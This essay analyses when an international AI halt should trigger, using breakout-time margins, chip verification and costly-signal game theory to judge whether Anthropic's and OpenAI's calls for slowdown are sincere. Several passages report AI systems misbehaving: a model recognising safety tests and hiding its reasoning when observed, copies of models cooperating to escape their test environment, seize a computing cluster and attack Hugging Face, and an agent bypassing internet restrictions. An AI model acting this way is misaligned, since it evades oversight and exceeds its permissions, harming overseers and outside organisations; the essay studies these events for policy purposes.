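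Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues in *阿莫代伊呼吁暂停AI开发的盲区* that companies which profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society should bear. Her objection would hold even if Amodei and every other executive were sincere. It is an argument for having governments set the thresholds, which Amodei also wants, and for giving people outside the industry a say in what they should be.

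### Countries that are further behind

Unlike China, most countries cannot hope to catch up within months. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. The column supports a slowdown and proposes using the time to develop ways of detecting secret development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities and a shared system for monitoring incidents. It proposes starting with voluntary promises, followed by binding rules and an international body to enforce them.

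According to the same column, nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. An international trigger would need one, and smaller countries have a reason to care who writes it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), an article in India's Business Standard, raises the concern that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, countries outside it will have less influence over rules that shape their own societies. The Korean column recommends that such "middle powers" pool their resources.

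Their position resembles that of countries without nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A country with no frontier lab gives up little chance of winning the AI race when the leaders slow down, and it faces the same accidents as everyone else, so it can favour a slowdown while resenting its exclusion from the talks. That might change if a trigger also stopped it from building models well below the frontier, or if the leaders used the slowdown to charge more for access to their models. But none of these writers speaks for a government, and a government that hoped to build its own AI industry might see the bargain differently.

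## Safety reasons for setting a trigger early

A government that did not care about keeping its lead could still want a halt long before AI became dangerous. If everyone could advance to the last safe level, anyone who then broke the rule would be one step from danger, and nobody would have time to intervene. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Häggström imagines driving near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge, and concludes that the driver should stop, not just slow down.

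The right margin between a halt trigger and dangerous AI capabilities depends on how long a violator would need to develop those capabilities. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem with Iran.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to break the rules. American officials put Iran's at two to three months before the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to stretch it to at least a year. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, a grade that suits power stations but not bombs. It also agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The negotiators worked backwards to these limits from the year of warning they wanted, even though a slightly larger stockpile would not have been dangerous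 in itself.

A proposal from September 2026 applies the same method to AI. It counts a system as dangerous if the system can carry out full recursive self-improvement or help someone create and release a deadly new virus. The permitted level is the highest one from which a skilled and well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years or more to build a dangerous system. The margin is this long because the estimates are so uncertain. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, slow-moving governments would still have time to act, but they might not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months.

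Breakout time shrinks quickly as the ceiling rises. A violator who starts from a better model has less far to go and works faster, because today's models already help researchers build the next ones. Suppose 100 is the dangerous level on some scale, and progress takes 24 months from 40 to 60, 12 months from 60 to 80 and six months from 80 to 100. The leader is at 60, and the laggard is six months behind at 55.

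| Ceiling | Breakout time | Leader must give up | Laggard must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60 | 18 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| 55 | 24 months | 5 points | Nothing |
| 45 | 36 months | 15 points | 10 points |

A ceiling of 80 is well short of danger but gives only six months' warning. A ceiling low enough to give two years' warning would require the leader to go back to the laggard's level, while the laggard would give up nothing.

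The author accepts that consequence, and thinks full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at present rates, so a margin of two to three years requires returning to less capable models. The proposal is to delete the weights, or trained parameters, of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This early trigger would set the leaders back most, because they would lose their best models and the lead that a freeze in place would have preserved.

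Deleting those models would set a violator back only as far as the best open-weight model, since anyone may already have a copy of that. The author estimates that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leaders, and IFP estimates about eight months. In the example, that would lengthen the breakout time from 18 months to between 24 and 26, so deletion alone could not raise it to three years. It might not even raise it to two, because engineers would remember how they built the deleted models.

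Limits on chips could make up some of the difference. The author suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips per owner might be as safe as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If research speed rose in proportion to chips, halving a violator's chips would double the 18 months to 36, and nobody would have to delete anything. But Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that halving the chips would extend the 18 months to only about 26.

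Under the proposal, the ceiling could also change. If someone leaked a method that made AI much more efficient, the authority could order the deletion of the best permitted model and lower the ceiling to the level of the previous one. If someone published the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

The proposal understates one similarity between uranium and AI. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the last stretch is short for uranium too. But a better AI model may speed up research, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The size of this effect is uncertain. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If AI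 did not speed up research at all, and progress from 60 to 100 took 18 months at a constant rate, a ceiling of 80 would give nine months' warning instead of six.

### What the margin has to cover

Some of the margin must allow for tests that miss what a model can do. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised safety tests about half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. These findings mainly concern whether Astra behaves well, while a capability trigger depends on what a model can do. A model that recognises a test could also hide its abilities, but the findings don't show that Astra did.

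Tests of a single model can also miss what many copies can do together. In the July incident that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, copies of unreleased OpenAI models cooperated to escape their test environment and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A trigger based on what one copy can do might allow a group of copies that already exceeds the intended limit.

Inspectors would also need time to find a hidden project. Most AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. It estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The group also thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal projects, according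 to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The missing chips could still support a large project. AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median estimate as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. These figures all come from the group that wrote Plan A, which says its members disagreed about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

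A hidden project also becomes more dangerous the later a halt begins. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a project that hid 1 percent of it would have four times as much computing power if the halt began two years later. The project would also start with better models. The same group therefore thinks that Plan A would work well if it began a year before AI could automate the coding in AI research, and even better if it began much earlier.

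Governments need time to respond once they find a violation. The Iran nuclear deal tried to speed this up by fixing the penalty in advance: UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019, but the European parties did not start the 30-day process until August 2025. They had been trying to save the deal, and Iran blamed its violations on the American withdrawal. An AI agreement could easily lead to similar arguments, and a margin of two or three years would be too short to cover a six-year delay.

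Governments have not yet agreed to a halt, and they lack good tools to verify one. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use AI chips. It thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Suitable monitoring technology will take one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the example, a leader that kept going for one of those years would move from 60 to 80, and the breakout time would fall from 18 months to six.

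If a halt came too late, the damage might be irreversible. If someone stole a nearly dangerous model and published it, no later agreement could remove every copy. This could happen even to a company that was careful about releasing its own models. Westover cites recent break-ins at Anthropic by outside researchers as a sign of weak security. Governments can lift a halt that came too early, though they cannot recover the lost time.

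Because a disaster would be far worse than a delay, a cautious person may accept a long margin for a small reduction in risk. If a disaster would be as bad as losing 1,000 months of benefits from further progress, setting the trigger a month earlier is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of disaster by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Adding up the margin

Suppose an agreement is already in force and its drafters want to know how high they can set the ceiling. The figures below are invented, and the ceilings use the same scale as before.

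| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far a model may be ahead of its test results | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| Time to detect a hidden project | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time to agree on a response and stop it | 3 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Total margin | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Highest ceiling that allows for it | 80 | 60 | 45 |

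With the leader at 60, it could carry on for another year under the low estimates, would have to stop where it is under the middle ones, and would have to delete its best models under the high ones. Three people who equally fear the same dangerous level could therefore propose very different triggers without caring who is ahead.

Adding up all the high estimates assumes that everything goes wrong at once, which may be too cautious. If the errors were independent, the drafters could combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The high estimates exceed the middle ones by 4, 6 and 8 months, so the combined allowance is about 11 months and the total margin is 29. That still puts the ceiling at about 51, below the leader and the laggard. But the errors may not be independent. A violator good at hiding chips from inspectors might also be good at hiding test results, and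 weak evidence would give governments more to argue about.

### When a halt comes too early

A halt can also come before researchers can make good use of it, which is why Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023. He compares studying AI's dangers on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly.

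If Amodei is right, deleting the strongest models would destroy the best material for safety research. An authority could keep a few copies in a secure facility for approved researchers, but those copies would be an obvious target for thieves. Westover, who wants to slow down now, also accepts that it might be better to keep developing AI until it can help secure the companies' systems, and then pause to do that work.

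But Amodei's argument doesn't show when to halt, because the next model will usually be more informative than the last. It also applies to only some of the work that a halt would allow. Engineers could have spent 2023 developing ways to monitor chips or protecting model weights from theft, neither of which required a more capable model. An early halt now could give them time for the same work.

The benefits that an early halt would delay could also be large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If further progress would save lives, delaying it unnecessarily by a year would mean more deaths. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's systems could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, and Rodriguez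 agrees. Those gains would make a halt less harmful, but they wouldn't help a patient whose treatment depends on a more capable model.

A halt may also achieve little if developers catch up quickly afterwards. Lifland estimates that delaying a new model's main training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the delay. His group estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have more effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a trigger which stops only large training runs might delay the danger by just a few days.

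Leicht (2026) thinks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that stopping AI progress and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. That could happen if an outsider had caught up, or if the parties had stockpiled chips that they could all turn to research at once. An early halt carries more of this risk because it has to last longer to cover the same dangerous period. If governments could sustain a halt for only two years, those years might be more useful later, when researchers had better models to study and inspectors had working tools.

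### Evidence and guesswork

Detection time is the easiest part of the margin to support with evidence. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. Repeated trials would show how quickly inspectors notice a violation, although a government hiding a large data centre would have more resources than a team in a contest. The supply of new chips is also easy to watch, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes only about 60 of these machines a year, each priced at $200 million to $400 million.

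Researchers could partly measure test error by comparing the abilities testers found in a model at release with those users had found six months later. This would give a minimum estimate of the error, because nobody can count the abilities that both groups missed. Response time is mostly a guess because, although governments can practise their procedures, an exercise can't show whether they would confront a powerful rival over ambiguous evidence.

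The weakest estimate is how many years away the danger is. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while the research organisation METR uses a simple model to project that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. A three-year margin would mean deleting existing models if danger is two years away, but would allow two more years of progress if it is five years away. No experiment available today can settle which timeline is right, so nobody can yet show that a particular ceiling gives two to three years' warning.

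Existing proposals reflect this uncertainty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, of which four set limits on computing power and four leave the numbers open. The strictest of the four limits would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, while two would allow runs up to 10^27. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, they would take more than four years to grow from the lower limit to the higher one.

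Drafters could still revise a trigger as they replaced guesses with measurements. If trials showed that inspectors could find a hidden project in two months instead of six, the middle estimate of the margin would fall from 18 months to 14, and the ceiling could rise from 60 to about 67.

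## Telling sincere caution from an attempt to lock in a lead

A government that is behind can see that a leader has proposed an early trigger, but not whether the leader is motivated by a shrinking lead or by fear of disaster. A strategic leader would want the halt even if it saw no danger, while a cautious leader would want it even if it had to give up its lead. Some leaders would want it in either case, and others only if it both reduced the danger and preserved the lead. Nobody can test what a leader would want in these hypothetical cases, so the government that is behind has to judge from what the leader says and does.

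### How much a proposal reveals

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. In terms of odds,

odds of caution after = odds of caution before × (chance that a cautious leader would do this / chance that a strategic leader would).

Suppose a laggard initially thinks the leader is 30 percent likely to be cautious and 70 percent likely to be strategic. These percentages and the others in the table are invented.

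| What the laggard sees | Chance if cautious | Chance if strategic | Laggard's belief that the leader is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 30% |
| The leader proposes an early freeze | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| It then stops alone for six months | 40% | 5% | 79% |
| Or it does not stop alone | 60% | 95% | 23% |

A proposal to halt gives the laggard little evidence about the leader's motives, because sincerely cautious and strategic leaders would both usually make one. Stopping alone is strong evidence of sincere caution, because a strategic leader would almost never do it. Failing to stop alone is much weaker evidence of a strategic motive, since most cautious leaders wouldn't stop alone either.

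The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. If an ally of the leader began at 80 percent, it would be at 82 percent after the proposal. The ally and the laggard would still disagree almost as much as before, even though both had seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly.

An observer can repeat the multiplication for each new act, but only if the acts are separate pieces of evidence. If a company about to sell shares admits inspectors, delays a model and publishes a risk report, all to reassure investors, the three acts should count for little more than one.

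### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that shows a motive because a party without that motive would find it too expensive. The idea comes from economics, where Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Education costs less able workers 1 per unit and able workers half as much. An employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If the employer requires 1.5 units, an able worker gets the education because he spends 0.75 to gain 1. A less able worker does not, because he would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can then tell them apart, even if education teaches them nothing useful.

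The method works for any education requirement between 1 and 2 units, because everybody would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one. It also depends on education costing the two groups different amounts.

A leader that stops alone is in a similar position. Suppose that convincing the laggard of its caution is worth 6 to either kind of leader. A strategic leader loses 2 for each month it stops, but a cautious one loses only 1 because it values the reduction in danger. Both would stop for two months if that would convince the laggard, and neither would stop for seven. Only a stop of between three and six months would tell them apart, so a short pause may be sincere without proving that the leader is cautious.

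*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two main ways for states to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. A leader who makes a public threat, for instance, may lose support at home by backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although that carries a greater risk of war. An AI company sinks costs when it delays a product and loses the sales, and it ties its hands when it makes a promise to pause that would be expensive to break.

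Real acts are often less clear signals of intent. Mobilising troops costs money but also makes victory more likely if war comes. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) finds that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. Many safety measures have a similar side benefit. A company that stops training for a month to improve its security loses time but also makes its models harder for rivals to steal.

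### Building trust in stages

A laggard has to judge whether the other side is trustworthy, and Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applies costly signals to that question. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. His historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

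In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a version of Kydd's model in a laboratory. Two players choose twice whether to cooperate, first for small stakes and then for large ones. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. An exploited player loses 1, and both players get nothing if neither cooperates.

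Let t be the chance that the other player is benign, and let the first round be worth a fraction α of the second. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, and has a chance t of gaining 2 in the second by exploiting a trusting partner. The pretence doesn't pay if α is greater than 2t. A benign player takes a risk by cooperating first, but it is worth taking if α × (1 − 2t) is less than 2t. When trust is below a half, cooperation in the first round therefore identifies a benign player if

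2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

At 20 percent trust, the first round has to be worth between 40 and 67 percent of the second. At 10 percent trust, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent. A suitable first step always exists in theory, but a distrustful pair could easily choose one that is too trivial to prove anything or too risky to take.

The players in the laboratory, mostly undergraduates, behaved roughly as Kydd's model predicts but with much less trust. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much as the second, they made nearly 85 percent. But even at the most favourable stakes, only a little over 40 percent of benign pairs ended up cooperating in the second round. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at stakes that should have let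 them succeed. Many players were too pessimistic about a partner who had just cooperated. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials may reason better than students, but a leader that made a real sacrifice could still fail to convince its rival.

### Firms that do more than the law requires

A costly act can be informative even when everyone knows the motive is profit. Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) considers two firms that can use a dirty method or a cleaner, more expensive one. The government wants to require the clean method only if the extra cost is low, but only the firms know the cost. One firm is better at clean production than the other.

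The better firm's profits in one of Denicolò's numerical examples are as follows, with each firm's profit set at 100 when both use the dirty method.

| | Clean method cheap | Clean method expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the dirty method | 100 | 100 |
| Better firm alone uses the clean method | 100 | 56 |
| Government requires the clean method | 156 | 127 |

The better firm wants the rule whether clean production is cheap or expensive, because the rule hurts its rival more. The government therefore learns nothing from the firm's announcement that clean production is cheap, but it can learn something if the firm adopts the clean method before it has to. If the method is expensive, adopting it early to make it look cheap costs the firm 44 at first and earns it 27 later, so the bluff is worthwhile only if the period under the rule matters at least 1.65 times as much as the period before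 it.

If the future matters less than that, only a firm with low costs goes beyond the law, and the government can safely require the clean method. If the future matters more, a firm with high costs sometimes goes beyond the law too. Suppose the government at first thinks the clean method is 20 percent likely to be cheap and would regulate at 50 percent. In Denicolò's equilibrium, the high-cost firm then bluffs a quarter of the time by adopting the method early. Early adoption therefore raises the government's estimate to exactly 50 percent, and it regulates only sometimes. Some of its rules will do more harm than good because the method is actually expensive.

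Denicolò suggests that the oil company Arco may have sent such a signal in California. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the state's air regulator to base its 1996 standards on that fuel. Arco supported the new rules, which raised refining costs, while the industry association strongly opposed them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, so Arco may well have gained. Denicolò also cites DuPont's support for limits on CFCs.

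The firm's motive is the same in every version of the model, so its conduct shows only what the rule would cost. Similarly, an AI company that invites inspectors in and then asks for a law requiring them everywhere gives the government evidence that a frontier company can afford inspection, though not necessarily that a smaller competitor can. The government can use that evidence without deciding whether the company is public-spirited.

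Firms also exceed legal standards to prevent stricter rules, which would explain voluntary safety measures by a company that lobbies against legislation. This explanation does not fit Anthropic well, since Amodei is asking for legislation.

### Tests and ways round them

An observer who still wants to know the motive can look at several kinds of conduct, though each test below could misclassify a strategic leader as cautious or a cautious one as strategic.

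| Test | How a strategic leader could pass | How a cautious leader could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop first and alone? | It stops briefly, or when it had to stop anyway | It thinks a careless rival would take the lead |
| Would it accept a common ceiling or delete its own best models? | It offers to, expecting others to refuse | It fears a rival's victory as well as the technology |
| Does it let outsiders inspect it? | It shows them only what does it no harm | It fears that they will leak dangerous methods |
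| Did it hold the same view when it was behind? | It wanted to slow the leader then | It changed its mind when the evidence changed |
| Does it leave rivals' supplies alone? | It lets somebody else restrict them | It wants to slow a careless rival |
| Does its trigger track a named danger? | It picks a danger that begins where it now stands | The danger really does begin there |

### Stopping first

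OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, according to the August Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company said it needed stronger controls before continuing.

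On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that decision in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

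OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals to stop, so it risked its lead. This is evidence that it wasn't trying to lock in a lead, but a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Customers will not pay for an agent that ignores its instructions, and another attack could bring lawsuits when the Senate was already investigating the one in July. If 90 percent of cautious companies and 60 percent of purely commercial ones would have paused after such incidents, an observer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI was cautious should raise that to 39 percent. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence than the two-week pause, because OpenAI gave up the expected sales of a finished product and announced no date for recovering them.

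Anthropic's change of policy in February is harder to interpret. The company had tried to bind itself by promising to pause whenever safeguards fell short, but the promise was self-imposed and the company could withdraw it. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop alone is weak evidence of its motive. A company trying to lock in a lead would have been glad to drop the promise, and so would a cautious company have dropped it if it believed Anthropic's argument. But the change makes Anthropic's other promises less convincing. Amodei wrote in November that if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out or why he would then stop. Anthropic could answer by naming the test results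 that would make it stop and giving an outsider the power to enforce the decision.

### Letting inspectors in

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators who could publish without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October.

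The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Anthropic also said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it only removed confidential information and did not seek the right to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

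Both companies have real secrets to protect, but the same information can also be evidence of danger. In July's Hugging Face case, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, though the researchers said their main findings had not changed. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

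Anthropic's terms then improved. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, but METR can publicly question those removals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

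So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, is at that level. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review.

Some of METR's access also predates the September promise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An observer judging whether the pacing campaign is sincere should count only what Anthropic has added since then. It has still added a good deal, including daily access and encouragement for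 staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement. METR's access is therefore better evidence of the company's present intentions than of how it would treat an unwelcome report.

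Caution can also be a reason to keep outsiders away. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills in the summer, after the models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside testers work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced, and that such tests reward persistence in getting round obstacles. The company resumed the tests under new rules. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had turned testers away might have concluded that it was hiding something.

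Even with perfect access, the laggard would learn more about whether the leader was cheating than about why it wanted a halt. A leader trying to lock in its advantage could welcome inspectors if it intended to obey the freeze, since the freeze would preserve its lead and the inspectors would watch its rivals as well.

### Ceilings, deletions and named dangers

A leader's attitude to a common ceiling should be more revealing, because a ceiling would remove the advantage that a strategic leader wants to keep. But offering one proves little if the leader is sure that others will refuse, as China was when it proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in 1963. The laggard could test the leader's sincerity by accepting, because the leader would then have to begin serious negotiations or find an excuse not to.

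A leading company's offer to delete its best models would be even stronger evidence of sincere caution, if inspectors could check that it had kept no copies. No leading company is known to have made such an offer. But a cautious company could have a good reason to refuse, since its safety researchers might need those models to study what goes wrong.

An observer may need time to tell whether a trigger is tied to a danger or to the leader's own position. Suppose a leader at 100 on some index proposes a halt at 100 because of the risk of cyberattacks. A year later it has reached 110 and proposes a halt at 110 for the same reason. Unless the leader can point to better defences or new test results, the observer should suspect that it raised the threshold because its own score had risen. A cautious leader can avoid that suspicion by publishing the test and the failing score in advance, and keeping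 both unchanged as its models improve.

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's top danger level for cyber capabilities, and as a result it kept the model's strongest functions from most customers. A company whose threshold merely followed its own progress would have tried to avoid that restriction. Amodei's checkpoints also name dangers, but they still lack agreed tests and scores.

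### Earlier views and rivals' supplies

A party's statements from before it was ahead are useful evidence because it cannot go back and change them. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to send, from indices, such as age, which they cannot alter. A ten-year record of caution is like an index because a company cannot produce one overnight, even if it can pay to send a signal today.

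Some of Amodei's record suggests sincere caution. He says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Alberto notes that he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. But he did not support a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and came to favour a slowdown only once Anthropic was at the front. Both the danger and Anthropic's position changed in those three years, so his change of mind is consistent with either sincere caution or an attempt to lock in a lead.

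A company's past calls for a slowdown would not settle whether its current caution is sincere. A company that is behind has a strategic reason to want the leader to stop, and if it later takes the lead, it has a strategic reason to want everyone to stop. Its repeated calls for a halt might look principled even if it was only following its interests. The most convincing record would come from a party that had asked for the same binding rule both when the rule would have helped it and when the rule would have hurt it.

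Anthropic clearly fails the test on rivals' supplies, since it wants tighter controls on chips for China. Even if Amodei wants the controls only for safety, Beijing can see from them that any safety he gains will come partly from putting China at a disadvantage. A rival that is behind has good reason to count that against the proposal, whatever it thinks of his motives.

### A leader that fears both disaster and its rival

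The hardest leader to judge is one that sincerely fears both losing control of AI and letting its rival win. Suppose this leader rates the harm from losing control at 100 and the harm from a rival's victory at 60. It believes that a common ceiling would let the rival catch up and then win if the agreement collapsed. A strategic leader has the same beliefs about its rival but does not worry about losing control.

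| | Continued race | Freeze in place | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a rival's victory | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Expected loss if the leader fears both | 16 | 5 | 20 |
| Expected loss if it fears only the rival | 6 | 3 | 18 |

Both leaders like the freeze best and the common ceiling least, so they would make the same proposal and reject the same counter-offer. Asking them to rank the options therefore could not tell them apart.

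The two leaders would react differently if the danger changed. If the chance of losing control in a race rose from 10 to 20 percent, the leader that fears both would expect to lose 26 by racing and accept the ceiling at 20. The strategic leader would still refuse. New evidence of danger, such as a serious accident, therefore tests the leader's motive, as long as the accident does not also alter the state of the race.

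A better-protected ceiling would also separate the two kinds of leader. If guarantees against a sudden dash for the lead cut the chance of a rival's victory under the ceiling to 15 percent, the leader that fears both would expect to lose 11 and accept. The strategic leader would refuse, because it would expect to lose 9 under the ceiling and only 6 from racing. If the guarantees cut that chance below 10 percent, both would accept, and the laggard would no longer need to know which kind it faced.

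Amodei appears to have mixed motives, since he fears both losing control of AI and a victory for authoritarian states. After the attack on Hugging Face, he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking for one. Someone who feared losing control would react this way, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time.

For Amodei, the two motives are also connected. He believes that Anthropic can persuade other companies to adopt its safety practices, and can do so more effectively when it is in the lead. Anyone who accepts that theory has a safety reason to protect the company's lead. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic could still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. thezvi considers this a poor trade because Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race as well as to improve their safety, though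 Amodei could be wrong about the trade and still be sincere.

### When motive matters

The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. As a guess, a cautious company might be 1.5 times as likely as a strategic one to give METR such broad access, and 1.2 times as likely to delay its next model by six weeks. It might be only 0.8 times as likely to drop its pledge to pause and 0.7 times as likely to ask for tighter controls on a rival's chips. These ratios multiply to almost exactly 1, so the evidence would barely change the confidence of a Chinese official who began 20 percent sure that Anthropic was cautious rather than strategic, or of an American official who began 70 percent sure.

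Other guesses would give a different answer, but only very lopsided ones would make the two officials agree. OpenAI's record is slightly more favourable on stopping alone and less favourable on inspection. Neither company has yet made a sacrifice so large that only a cautious company would make it. The evidence does count against the simplest charge, that the companies want a freeze to lock in their lead, because both have slowed some of their own work and neither has asked for a freeze.

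Motive matters most where an agreement leaves the leader free to choose. If the agreement does not define a training run, a strategic leader will look for a definition that lets it continue, and a cautious one will be less inclined to. Motive also affects how readily a leader shares safety research and whether it agrees to end the halt once the danger has passed. But governments change and companies rewrite their policies, so even if a laggard judges the leader's motives correctly today, they may be different in a few years.

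Suppose the laggard would lose 10 units if the leader secretly cheated. A strategic leader would cheat 40 percent of the time and a cautious one 5 percent. A laggard that thinks the leader is 30 percent likely to be cautious expects to lose about 3 units. If the leader stopped alone for six months and this raised the laggard's estimate to 79 percent, the expected loss would fall to about 1.2. Inspectors who prevented nine out of ten violations would cut the loss from 3 to 0.3 without changing the laggard's opinion of the leader.

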